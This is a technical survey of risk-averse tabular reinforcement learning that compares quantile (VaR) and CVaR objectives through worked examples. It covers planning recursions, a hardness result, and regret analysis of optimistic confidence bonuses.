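# Quantile and tail-risk objectives in tabular reinforcement learning: confidence bonuses, regret bounds and the role of the risk level tau

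## What does it mean to maximise a quantile of the return?

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, collecting numerical rewards as they go. Most of its theory ranks ways of behaving by the average reward they earn, but two medical treatments can have the same average benefit even if one occasionally does great harm. A risk-averse learner focuses instead on the low end of the distribution, and two criteria are common. One is a low quantile, such as the level that the outcome reaches or exceeds with 90% probability. The other is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), such as the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. These criteria can rank the same two options in opposite orders.

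### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions and runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. The MDP is "tabular" when S and A are finite, so that a learner can keep a separate count for every state and action. In a medical problem, the states might describe a patient's health and the actions might be to start treatment or to wait.

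A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history of the episode so far, and for risk-averse objectives it sometimes has to: Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, note that every policy with the best quantile may depend on history. A patient who has already done well can afford a gamble that another patient in the same state cannot. (One running number, the budget, turns out to carry enough of that history for CVaR.)

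The return X is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Because the transitions are random, a policy produces a distribution of returns. Comparing two policies requires reducing each distribution to a single number, and the objective specifies which number to use.

### The quantile

For a risk level tau between 0 and 1, the tau-quantile of the return X is the smallest x such that P(X ≤ x) is at least tau. In finance it is called value-at-risk, or VaR. The return is at least this large with probability at least 1 − tau, which makes the criterion easy to explain to the people affected by the result. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) gives the example of a physician who chooses a drug regime to maximise the 0.10-quantile of a cautious patient's health improvement. The patient then has at least a 90% chance of improving by that amount or more.

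The quantile ranges from the lowest possible return at tau = 0 to the highest at tau = 1, so maximising it is cautious only when tau is small. At tau = 0.95 the learner favours policies that achieve high returns when luck is good.

A return distribution can have more than one tau-quantile. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) gives an example with three outcomes, from worst to best, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The worst outcome is a 0.5-quantile because half the probability lies at or below it. The middle outcome is also a 0.5-quantile because half the probability lies at or above it. The definition above picks the lower of the two, while Hau and colleagues use the upper. The choice matters only when the cumulative probability equals tau exactly, which can easily happen in small finite problems.

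### CVaR

CVaR at level tau is the average return over the worst tau fraction of outcomes. Equivalently, it is the average of all the quantiles at levels below tau. Both descriptions are awkward to optimise, and most of the algorithms start from a third:

CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − (1/tau) · E[(b − X)+] }

Here b is a threshold and (b − X)+ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below b, or zero if it does not. The formula comes from *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, in which Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to choose portfolios and pointed out that the same calculation also gives VaR.

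This is because raising b by a tiny amount increases the first term by that amount, while the shortfall grows only in the outcomes where the return is below b, so the penalty increases by that amount times P(X < b)/tau. Raising b therefore increases the objective as long as less than a tau fraction of the outcomes lies below it, and stops doing so once the fraction passes tau, which happens at the tau-quantile. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) states that the optimal thresholds are exactly the points from the lower tau-quantile to the upper one, including both ends.

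Substituting the quantile q for b gives CVaR = q − (1/tau) · E[(q − X)+]. The two objectives differ only in that CVaR subtracts a penalty for returns below q.

With returns between 0 and 1 and tau = 1, the threshold b = 1 is optimal, and the formula becomes 1 − E[1 − X], which is the mean. As tau approaches 0, the factor 1/tau makes the penalty for any shortfall grow without bound, so the optimal b cannot exceed the worst return, and CVaR becomes the worst case. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, describe the objective as ranging between these two extremes. The quantile also approaches the worst return as tau approaches 0, but at tau = 1 it is the maximum return, not the mean.

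### Two policies, two answers

A minimal example is an MDP with one state, one step and two actions. Policy A always returns 0.5. Policy B returns 1 with probability 0.94 and 0 with probability 0.06.

| | Mean | Quantile, tau = 0.10 | CVaR, tau = 0.10 | Quantile, tau = 0.05 | CVaR, tau = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | 0.94 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

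At tau = 0.10, B's quantile is 1, well above A's, because B returns 0 with probability only 0.06, which is less than 0.10. But A has the higher CVaR. The worst tenth of B's outcomes consists of probability 0.06 at return 0 and 0.04 at return 1, so B's CVaR is 0.4. The formula gives the same value, since with b = 1 the expected shortfall is 0.06 and 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 0.4. At tau = 0.05, the worst twentieth of B's outcomes is all zeros, and A has both the higher quantile and the higher CVaR.

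The average must count only 0.04 of the probability at return 1. CVaR is often described as the expected return given that the return is at or below the quantile. For B at tau = 0.10, that description gives 0.94, because the quantile is 1 and every outcome is at or below it. Wang, Kallus and Sun give that version only for continuous returns, where no single value has positive probability. In tabular problems, single values often do have positive probability, so the threshold formula is the safe one to use.

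The quantile and CVaR objectives lead to different policies when tau is between 0.06 and 0.12. Under the quantile objective, B is better than A once tau exceeds 0.06. Above that level, B's CVaR is 1 − 0.06/tau, which exceeds 0.5 only when tau is greater than 0.12.

At tau = 0.06 exactly, B's lower quantile is 0 and its upper quantile is 1, and the CVaR formula gives b − b = 0 for every threshold b between them. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, uses a return of this kind to show that the best threshold need not be unique, which complicates any proof that needs the learner to converge to a single quantile.

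### What the quantile leaves out

Suppose B's bad outcome improves from 0 to 0.3. Its 0.10-quantile stays at 1, but its CVaR rises from 0.4 to 0.58, enough to overtake A. If the bad outcome is instead a loss of 100, the 0.10-quantile is still 1, but CVaR falls to about −60. The quantile depends on how often the return drops below a level, not on how far it drops, which is a serious omission for a physician or a bank.

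The other difficulty is that the quantile can jump when the failure probability or tau changes slightly. With tau fixed at 0.10, raising B's failure probability from 0.099 to 0.100 lowers the quantile from 1 to 0, while CVaR falls only from 0.01 to 0. At B's original failure probability, raising tau from 0.06 to 0.061 moves the quantile from 0 to 1. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is continuous in the risk level for every distribution, and show by example that VaR is not.

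Jumps in the quantile matter to a learner because it has to estimate the probabilities. After 100 tries of B, the observed failure rate has a standard error of about 0.024 around the true 0.06, so ten failures would be unlucky but plausible. The estimated 0.10-quantile of B would then be 0, whereas with nine failures it would be 1, the true value. CVaR changes more gradually, with an estimate of 0.1 after nine failures and 0 after ten, against a true value of 0.4. However, it multiplies the error in the failure rate by 1/tau, which is ten here. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) plans with a smoothed version of the quantile because of this sensitivity. Regret bounds for the unsmoothed quantile depend on how close the policies are to such a jump.

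VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose two bonds each default with probability 0.04, never both at once. At level 0.05, each bond alone has a VaR of zero, because its default probability is below 0.05. A portfolio of both suffers a default with probability 0.08, so its VaR is the full value of a bond. VaR therefore makes spreading the money look riskier than putting it all in one bond. This is a special case of an example in Acerbi and Tasche, who show that CVaR never penalises diversification in this way. Risk theorists call a measure "coherent" if it meets this requirement and a few others; CVaR is coherent and VaR is not.

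The Basel Committee (2016) accepted part of this argument. In its revised market-risk rules for banks, it replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, to capture "tail risk".

Some researchers still defend the quantile. Gilbert and colleagues point out that it requires only a ranking of episodes from worse to better, not a measure of how much worse. This is an advantage when nobody can put a credible number on a disaster. Hau and colleagues add that VaR is easier to check against past data, and that regulators kept it for one class of risk for this reason.

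### "Level tau" names two problems

A paper that optimises at risk level tau may be solving either of these problems, and the symbol for the risk level does not show which. *R2L* (2025) uses the subscript tau for both VaR and CVaR of the return, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) uses alpha for both. Regulators define the level on losses instead of returns, so the 97.5th percentile that the Bank for International Settlements prescribes for expected shortfall corresponds to tau = 0.025 for returns.

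A general theorem may not cover both CVaR and VaR. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) defines a family of objectives as weighted averages of the quantiles of the return. The family includes CVaR, which spreads the weight evenly over the levels from 0 to tau, and VaR, which puts all of it on tau. But the regret bound assumes that the cumulative weight rises no faster than some fixed rate. CVaR meets this condition with a rate of 1/tau. The theorem does not apply to VaR, because its cumulative weight jumps from 0 to 1 at tau, which no finite rate allows.

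### Regret

A learner that starts out ignorant of the transition probabilities will play some bad policies before it finds good ones. Regret adds up the cost. Over K episodes, with policy k played in episode k, the two versions are:

- Quantile regret: the sum over k of (the best tau-quantile any policy achieves − the tau-quantile of policy k).
- CVaR regret: the sum over k of (the best CVaR any policy achieves − the CVaR of policy k).

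*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the first, and Wang, Kallus and Sun use the second. Both compare the values of policies under the true distribution of returns, not the observed returns, so a single lucky episode does not lower the regret. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero. The usual target is regret that grows like the square root of K.

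Low regret for one objective does not imply low regret for the other. At tau = 0.10, a learner that plays A for 1,000 episodes has no CVaR regret, but its quantile regret grows by 0.5 per episode and reaches 500. If it plays B throughout instead, it has no quantile regret, but its CVaR regret grows by 0.1 per episode and reaches 100.

### Two ways to scale the rewards

Regret is measured in units of reward, so a bound is hard to interpret without knowing how large the rewards can be. Wang, Kallus and Sun assume that rewards are nonnegative and that the *whole return* lies between 0 and 1, as does Chen. Bastani and colleagues and both quantile-regret papers assume that *each step's reward* lies between 0 and 1, so the return can be as large as H.

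Dividing every reward by H also divides the quantile, the CVaR and both regrets by H. With H = 20, for example, a regret of 300 under per-step scaling becomes 15 once the return is normalised. Conversely, a bound for normalised returns, if multiplied by H, also covers the per-step setting.

The two assumptions still differ. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) compares them for the ordinary mean objective. Dividing per-step rewards by H limits the reward at each step to 1/H. A bound on the total allows the whole reward to come from one step, as in a task that gives a reward only for success at the end. Bounding the total is therefore the weaker assumption, and a result proved under it covers more problems.

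One regret bound can look much better than another only because the return is scaled differently. In the CVaR theorem of Bastani and colleagues, regret grows with the horizon H as H to the power 3/2. Wang, Kallus and Sun quote the same result with the square root of H because they divide the return by H.

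## How is the best risk-averse policy computed when the environment is known?

If the agent knows every transition probability and reward, computing the best policy is called planning. The standard method for maximizing the mean is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and stores the best average reward still to come from each state. At each earlier step, it takes each action's immediate reward, adds the average of the stored values over the possible next states, and picks the action with the highest total. The resulting policy depends only on the current state and the step number. Such a policy can be far from the best for the quantile and for CVaR.

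### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose an episode has two rewards. The first is 0 or 0.25 with equal probability, and the agent cannot influence it. The agent then finds itself in the same state either way, and chooses between a sure 0.25 and a fair gamble that pays 0.5 or nothing. The mean return is 0.375 whatever the agent does, but the quantile and CVaR depend on the choice:

| Choice after 0 | Choice after 0.25 | Returns and probabilities | Quantile, tau = 0.3 | CVaR, tau = 0.3 |
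|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.25 (1/2), 0.5 (1/2) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 (1/4 each) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0 (1/4), 0.5 (3/4) | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Safe | Gamble | 0.25 (3/4), 0.75 (1/4) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Gambling after a first reward of 0 and playing safe after 0.25 gives a quantile of 0.5. A policy that ignores the first reward must gamble with the same probability in both cases. Whatever that probability is, the policy's return is 0.25 or less exactly half the time. Since half is more than the risk level of 0.3, the policy's quantile is at most 0.25.

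Maximizing CVaR can also require a policy that remembers past rewards. In this example, memory does not help at tau = 0.3, because always playing safe is optimal. But if the gamble pays 0.6 instead of 0.5 and tau is 0.8, gambling only after a first reward of 0 gives a CVaR of 0.35, while the best policy that ignores the first reward gets 0.344.

Gilbert and colleagues give two reasons why the quantile is hard to optimise. It is non-linear, meaning the quantile of a mixture of outcomes is not the average of their quantiles, so the averaging step in dynamic programming fails. It is also dynamically inconsistent, meaning a plan that is best at the start may not look best halfway through. In the example, once the agent has received 0, the safe action has the better 0.3-quantile, because the gamble's is 0. The safe action is also better after the agent has received 0.25. An agent that re-solves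 the problem at each step therefore always plays safe and gets a quantile of 0.25, half of what was available.

Gilbert and colleagues therefore adopt resolute choice, a term from decision theory meaning that the agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. The methods below also take this approach. Sticking to the plan can be uncomfortable in practice, since the plan with the best quantile in this example takes a gamble just after a bad start and ends with nothing a quarter of the time.

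### CVaR: carrying a budget

Wang and colleagues build on a solution that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011. It starts from the threshold formula for CVaR, which turns the planning problem into two maximisations:

max over policies, max over b of { b − (1/tau) · E[(b − X)+] }

Two maximisations can change places without affecting the result, so the search over b can go on the outside:

max over b of { b − (1/tau) · min over policies of E[(b − X)+] }

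With b fixed, the inner problem is to minimise the expected shortfall at the end of the episode. Dynamic programming can solve this because an expectation can be computed by averaging over next states. The shortfall depends on the rewards already collected, but only through their sum, so the agent needs to track just one extra number, the budget, which is b minus the rewards so far.

Let V_h(s, b) be the smallest expected shortfall that the agent can achieve from step h onward, in state s with budget b. The Bellman equations, which link each step to the next, are:

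- After the last step, V_{H+1}(s, b) = max(b, 0).
- At step h, V_h(s, b) = min over actions a of E[V_{h+1}(s′, b − r)], where r is the reward and s′ the next state.

These are the equations of an ordinary MDP, called the augmented MDP, whose states are (state, budget) pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that, for episodes of fixed length, the resulting deterministic policy has the smallest expected shortfall of all policies, including those that use the whole history. To run it, the agent starts with the best budget b and subtracts each reward as it arrives.

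In the version of the example where the gamble pays 0.6, suppose the agent reaches its choice with a budget B between 0.25 and 0.6. Playing safe leaves a shortfall of B − 0.25, and gambling leaves B/2 on average, so gambling is better when B is above 0.5. If the budget starts at b = 0.6, a first reward of 0 leaves it at 0.6, and the agent gambles. A first reward of 0.25 reduces it to 0.35, and the agent plays safe. The expected shortfall under this policy is 0.2, and with tau = 0.8 the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.35.

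Once the budget reaches zero, the shortfall is zero whatever happens next, so every action is equally good. This explains the tie in the table. At tau = 0.3 the best threshold is b = 0.25, so a first reward of 0.25 uses up the budget, and the safe action and the gamble then give the same CVaR. If anything besides CVaR matters, the planner needs another rule to break such ties.

The outer search over b may have to compare several local peaks. For a fixed policy, the expression in braces is concave in b, so it has no separate local peaks. But the best policy changes with b, and the maximum of several concave functions can have more than one peak. In the example, the maximum rises to 0.35 at b = 0.6, falls to 0.3125 at b = 0.75, and rises again to 0.319 at b = 0.85, where the best policy is to gamble every time. A search that started at b = 0.8 and only moved uphill would stop at b = 0.85 and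 miss the higher peak at b = 0.6.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by trying every b on a grid. They round each reward up to a multiple of a small number eta, so the budget also moves in steps of eta and the table of values is finite. One planning pass then takes time proportional to S²AH/eta². Rounding adds at most eta per step, or H·eta to the whole return. They bound the resulting loss in CVaR by H·eta/tau, but the tighter bound H·eta also holds, because changing each outcome by at most H·eta changes the average of the worst ones by at most H·eta. A learner incurs this loss in every episode, so it needs a finer grid when K is large.

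### The quantile: searching over targets

No threshold formula turns the quantile into an expected cost, but a closely related quantity, the probability that the return exceeds a given target w, is an expectation. Gilbert and colleagues give the agent a utility of 1 at the end of the episode if the return is above w, and 0 otherwise. Maximising the expected utility is again an ordinary planning problem, in which the agent keeps track of its state and the reward it has accumulated.

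If the highest achievable probability of exceeding a target w is more than 1 − tau, some policy has a tau-quantile above w, and the planner should try a higher target. Otherwise, no policy does, and the planner should try a lower one. The planner can find the best quantile this way by binary search, halving the range of possible targets each time. For returns between 0 and 1, ten rounds locate the best quantile to within 0.001.

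In the original two-step example with tau = 0.3, the possible returns are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The best chance of getting more than 0.25 is 0.75, which is above 1 − tau = 0.7, so a quantile above 0.25 is possible. The best chance of getting more than 0.5 is only 0.25, so the highest achievable quantile is 0.5.

The right policy is the one that maximises the chance of getting more than 0.25, the next target down. The policy that maximises the chance of getting more than 0.5 gambles after a first reward of 0.25, and its quantile is only 0.25. Gilbert and colleagues point out that this problem arises only for the lower quantile. For the upper quantile, the policy with the best chance of getting *at least* the optimal value is optimal.

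### The quantile: tracking a level

Li and colleagues solve the problem for every risk level in one backward pass. Their value function v_h(s, q) is the best q-quantile of the rewards still to come from state s at step h. Suppose action a leads to state s_i with probability p_i and reward r_i. The agent wants a total of at least some amount z and can accept missing it with probability about tau. It can divide this allowance among the next states, letting a fraction q_i of the outcomes through s_i fall short. The recursion looks for the best division:

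v_h(s, tau) = max over a and (q_1, …, q_n) of the smallest r_i + v_{h+1}(s_i, q_i) among states with q_i < 1,

subject to p_1·q_1 + … + p_n·q_n ≤ tau.

A state with q_i = 1 drops out of the minimum because the plan disregards all outcomes from that state. A simple algorithm finds the best division. It starts with every q_i at zero, finds the next state with the lowest value, and raises that state's q_i until its value improves. It repeats the last two steps until the allowance runs out.

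In the two-step example, the first reward creates two branches, each with probability 1/2. At the second step, the best quantile is 0.25 for levels up to 0.5, where the agent plays safe, and 0.5 for higher levels, where it gambles. With both levels at zero, the totals are 0.25 on the branch with reward 0 and 0.5 on the other. Raising the weaker branch's level to 0.6 lifts its total to 0.5 and uses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the whole allowance. So the agent starts at level 0.3. After a reward of 0 it moves to level 0.6 and gambles, and after a reward of 0.25 it moves to level 0 and plays safe. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in general, with good results lowering the level and making the agent more cautious, and bad results raising it.

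If rewards are whole numbers no larger than R, the running time is proportional to ASH times the larger of RH and S. Li and colleagues have no such guarantee for other rewards, because the value function is a step function of q and its number of steps can grow exponentially as the recursion moves backwards. They suggest rounding the rewards or storing the function only at, say, 10,000 evenly spaced levels.

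Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found a small error in this recursion. For the lower quantile, which Li and colleagues define, the sum must be strictly less than tau. Policy B from the previous section, which fails with probability 0.06, shows why. At tau = 0.06, a constraint that allows equality lets the planner ignore the failure completely, because doing so brings the sum to exactly 0.06. The planner then returns the upper quantile, 1, instead of the lower one, 0. For the upper quantile, allowing equality is correct.

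### Why splitting the risk level fails for CVaR

Chow and colleagues proposed a similar recursion for CVaR in 2015, and it became popular. Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can give the wrong answer, however finely the planner divides up the risk levels. The recursion looks attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the range of a budget depends on the rewards.

The recursion rests on a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. Among the worst tau fraction of outcomes, let z_s be the share that passes through next state s, which has probability p_s. Those outcomes are the worst tau·z_s/p_s fraction of everything that can happen after s. The overall CVaR is therefore the average of the CVaRs after each state, at these adjusted levels, with weights z_s. Any other choice of shares would include outcomes that are not among the worst and give an average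 at least as high, so

CVaR_tau(X) = min over shares z of the sum over s of z_s · CVaR of the return through s at level tau·z_s/p_s.

The shares must add up to 1, and no adjusted level may exceed 1. To turn this into a planning method, Chow and colleagues chose the best action separately for each state and each adjusted level. This puts the maximisation over actions inside the minimisation over shares, but in the true problem the maximisation is outside.

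Hau and colleagues give a counterexample with tau = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1 the agent can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

If the agent takes the certain 0, its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half of its outcomes consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so its CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

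Let z be the share of state 1. The formula gives 10 − 10z for the certain action, which is lowest at z = 1. The gamble's value is lowest at z = 0.4. The recursion takes the higher of the two values at each z and then minimises over z, which gives 4 at z = 0.6. No policy achieves 4, because a policy must fix its action first, and the worst z then depends on that action. The difference in value caused by the order of maximising and minimising is called the saddle-point gap.

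The recursion can also produce the wrong policy, not just the wrong value. At z = 0.6 the adjusted level in state 1 is also 0.6, and at that level both actions have a CVaR of 0. The two actions therefore tie in the recursion, even though one leads to an overall CVaR of 0 and the other to −14.

Hau and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. They list several later papers that relied on the planning version, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

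The quantile does not have this problem because its formula takes a *maximum* over ways of dividing the risk level, which can be swapped with the maximum over policies. Hau and colleagues prove that the recursion is exact for VaR, both for evaluating a policy and for finding the best one. The budget method for CVaR also avoids the problem because it maximises over b.

Li and colleagues also give a level-tracking recursion for CVaR, but they define CVaR as the average of the *best* 1 − tau fraction of outcomes. This definition does not describe a risk-averse agent when the outcomes are rewards.

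### Learning the quantile from samples

The recursion of Li and colleagues needs the transition probabilities because they appear in the constraint. When the objective is the mean, Q-learning avoids this need by keeping an estimate of the value of each action in each state and adjusting it a little after every observed transition.

Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning to quantiles by combining it with the search over targets. Their algorithm learns a policy for the current target while adjusting that target, raising it if the estimated chance of reaching it is at least 1 − tau and lowering it otherwise. The target moves more and more slowly relative to the Q-learning updates, so it stays almost fixed while Q-learning adapts to it. They tested the method on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* with tau = 0.3. Over 10 million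 learning steps, the estimated chance of reaching the target approached the correct value of 1 − tau = 0.7.

In their 2024 paper on Q-learning, Hau and colleagues start from the level-tracking recursion instead, and remove the constraint with a neat trick. Draw a level u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently of the next state s′. Then, leaving out discounting:

value of action a in state s at level tau = tau-quantile of [ r + best value in s′ at level u ]

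The trick works because evaluating a quantile function at a uniformly random level gives a sample from its distribution. In the two-step example, the return on the right-hand side is 0.25 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 0.75 with probability 1/4, so its 0.3-quantile is 0.5, which is correct.

This distribution lists the best quantile at each level, and different policies achieve different entries. No single policy has this distribution of returns, since its mean is 0.5 and every policy in the example has a mean of 0.375. The list is enough for an agent that optimizes only one quantile, but not for CVaR, which averages over many of them. The worst 0.3 of this distribution averages 0.29, but the best CVaR that any single policy achieves is 0.25.

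During an episode, the agent updates its level much as it would update the budget. After each reward, it subtracts that reward from the total it was aiming for and moves to the lowest level at which the remainder is achievable.

The equation contains only a quantile of quantities the agent can observe or generate, so the agent can estimate it from sampled transitions. However, risk levels are continuous, so the algorithm has to work with a finite set of them. Quantile regression, the usual way to estimate a quantile from samples, also does not give a unique answer when a distribution has several tau-quantiles. Hau and colleagues handle both problems by using slightly lower and slightly higher risk levels, which give lower and upper bounds on the true value.

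The paper proves that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy, and describes it as the first method to do so for VaR without a model of the environment. In experiments on small problems, the algorithm reached the same values as dynamic programming with known probabilities. But the convergence guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data. It does not bound how much the agent loses while learning, and the paper gives no regret rate.

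### The cost of an exact answer

All of these planning methods can become slow when the rewards have many digits, because the number of possible totals can double at every step. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues proved in 2026 that exact methods probably can't avoid this slowdown. Even evaluating the quantile of one fixed policy is PP-hard, and it remains so in an MDP with two states and one action.

PP, short for "probabilistic polynomial time", is the class of yes-or-no questions about whether more than half of the possible coin-flip outcomes in a fast randomized procedure lead to "yes". The better-known class NP covers questions about whether at least one outcome does, and every NP problem is also in PP. A problem is PP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would make every problem in PP fast to solve. In this proof, the fast solution may call the quantile algorithm many times, so the problem is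 called hard "under polynomial-time Turing reductions".

The proof starts from a counting problem. Given n items with whole-number weights and a bag with capacity C, do at least M different sets of items fit in the bag? The proof turns this into a quantile problem by building an MDP with one fair coin flip per item. If the coin lands heads, the agent moves to state 1 and receives a reward equal to the item's weight divided by W, the total weight of all items. Otherwise it moves to state 0 and receives nothing.

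Each of the 2^n sets of items is then equally likely, and the return is the weight of the chosen set divided by W. The probability that the return is at most C/W is the number of sets that fit, divided by 2^n. We set tau = (M − 1/2)/2^n. If at least M sets fit, this probability is above tau, and the tau-quantile is at most C/W. If fewer than M fit, the probability is below tau, and the quantile is larger than C/W. Comparing the quantile with C/W therefore answers the counting question.

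For example, with weights 1, 2 and 3 and a capacity of 3, five of the eight sets fit. To test whether at least five fit, we set tau to 4.5/8. The return is at most 3/6 with probability 5/8, so the quantile is at most 3/6 and the answer is yes. To test whether at least six fit, we set tau to 5.5/8. The quantile is then 4/6, which is above 3/6, so the answer is no.

The theorem also covers the average of the quantiles just below tau, which is the smoothed quantile that Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues use in their learning algorithm. Computing CVaR exactly is therefore hard too, because a fast exact method for it would give one for the smoothed quantile. Multiplying the CVaR at each of two nearby levels by its level and subtracting one product from the other gives the sum of the quantiles in between.

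Li and colleagues' polynomial running time for whole-number rewards is consistent with the hardness result. Their bound grows with R, the size of the largest reward, while in the hardness result, problem size is the length of the problem's written description. A reward that takes only 15 digits to write can make R around 10^15.

Rounding the rewards removes the obstacle by limiting the number of possible totals. If every reward is a multiple of eta and the original returns lie between 0 and 1, only about 1/eta + H totals are possible. For a fixed policy that depends on the state and the total so far, a program can work forward through the episode, storing the probability of each combination of state and total. Many sets of items that had slightly different weights now have the same weight, so the program handles them together.

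Rounding makes the answer approximate. Rounding up raises each return by at most H·eta, so it raises the quantile by at most that much, and a planner that optimises the rounded problem finds a policy whose true quantile is within H·eta of the best. The quantile does not jump here, because rounding changes the values of the outcomes but not their probabilities.

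## Why does a learner need a confidence bonus, and which way should it point?

The planning methods described so far need the transition probabilities. A learner must estimate these from its own episodes, so the policies it plays determine which data it gets. If early bad luck makes a good policy look bad, the learner may stop playing it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Confidence bonuses guard against this.

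### A learner with no bonus

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with one state and one step, where each action is called an arm. Suppose the objective is CVaR at tau = 0.1 and there are two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.3. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth of the risky arm's outcomes is half zeros and half ones, so its CVaR is 0.5, which is 0.2 higher than the safe arm's.

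A greedy learner pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm whose past rewards have the higher CVaR. With probability 0.05, the risky arm's first pull gives 0, so its estimated CVaR is 0 and the learner pulls the safe arm next. The safe arm always gives 0.3, so neither estimate changes and the learner never returns to the risky arm. Expected regret therefore keeps growing by at least 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per episode, or 1,000 over 100,000 episodes.

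The real figure is at least ten times as high, because the learner can also abandon the risky arm later. With one zero in n pulls, where n is at least 10, the estimated CVaR is 1 − 10/n. This is below 0.3 until n reaches 15, so a zero anywhere in the first 14 pulls makes the learner abandon the arm permanently. This happens with probability 1 − 0.95^14, or about 0.51.

A greedy learner that maximises the quantile has the same problem. The risky arm's 0.1-quantile is 1, but any zero in the first ten pulls lowers the estimate to 0. This happens with probability 0.40, and every later episode then adds 0.7 to the quantile regret.

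Starting with more data reduces the risk but does not remove it. For the ordinary mean objective, *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of exploratory pulls, there is a bandit problem on which playing greedily afterwards leads to regret proportional to the number of episodes. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, estimate how likely such a failure is by modelling customers who each choose between two products after reading all earlier reviews. If each product starts with N reviews and the products differ in average quality by less than about 1/√N, the probability that every customer picks the worse product is at least of order 1/√N. Making that bound ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many initial reviews for each product.

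*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that greedy learning succeeds in problems where knowing any inferior arm's reward, together with the known reward structure, is enough to identify that arm as inferior. The example has no such structure, since knowing that the safe arm's reward is 0.3 reveals nothing about the risky arm. Failures can also be easy to miss in testing. In a small example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a greedy learner has no regret after the initial pulls in at least 81% of runs, but never finds the best arm in at least 1%.

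A common fix is to take a random action occasionally. In a bandit, this would eventually bring the learner back to the risky arm. But in an MDP, random actions can take exponentially long to find a good policy, as Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) point out in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. If a reward requires the right choice between two actions at 20 steps in a row, purely random choices reach it about once in a million episodes.

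### Optimism

An optimistic learner adds to each estimate a confidence bonus large enough to cover the likely error, then plays the policy with the highest total. After a single pull that returns 0, the risky arm's true CVaR could still be almost anything between 0 and 1, so its bonus is large and the learner soon tries it again.

The regret argument is short. Suppose every total is at least the true value of its policy. Then in each episode

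true value of the best policy ≤ total for the best policy ≤ total for the policy played.

The first inequality is optimism, and the second holds because the learner plays the policy with the highest total. So the regret in that episode is at most the gap between the total and the true value for the policy played. If the estimate is off by no more than its bonus, this gap is at most twice the bonus. The argument works for the mean, the quantile and CVaR, and it does not require accurate estimates for policies the learner rarely plays.

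Either the policy played is nearly as good as the best one, or its bonus is large and playing it provides useful data. In a bandit, suppose an arm's gap to the best arm is at most c/√n after n pulls, for a constant c. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, an arm pulled n times contributes at most about 2c√n to the regret. With A arms and K episodes, the total is largest when the learner pulls every arm equally often, which gives a bound of about 2c√(AK). Quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles this bound.

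*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the bonus for average reward, with noise of variance 1 and mean rewards between 0 and 1. After n pulls, an arm's bonus is √(2 log(K²/δ)/n), where δ is a small failure probability chosen by the user. If an arm's mean is below the best by a gap Δ, the learner stops pulling it once twice its bonus is less than Δ, which takes about 8 log(K²/δ)/Δ² pulls. Clearly inferior arms therefore get few pulls, while slightly inferior ones get many more, but each of those pulls loses little reward on average.

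The bonus includes a logarithm to keep the probability of wrongly abandoning the best arm around 1/K, since that mistake can add regret in all K episodes. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a narrower bonus, with a confidence level that stays fixed as K grows, still leads to regret proportional to K. They also find that only some choices need to be optimistic. If only a fraction q of the customers use a sufficiently large bonus, the regret from exploration rises by a factor of about 1/q, because the others learn from the optimists' reviews.

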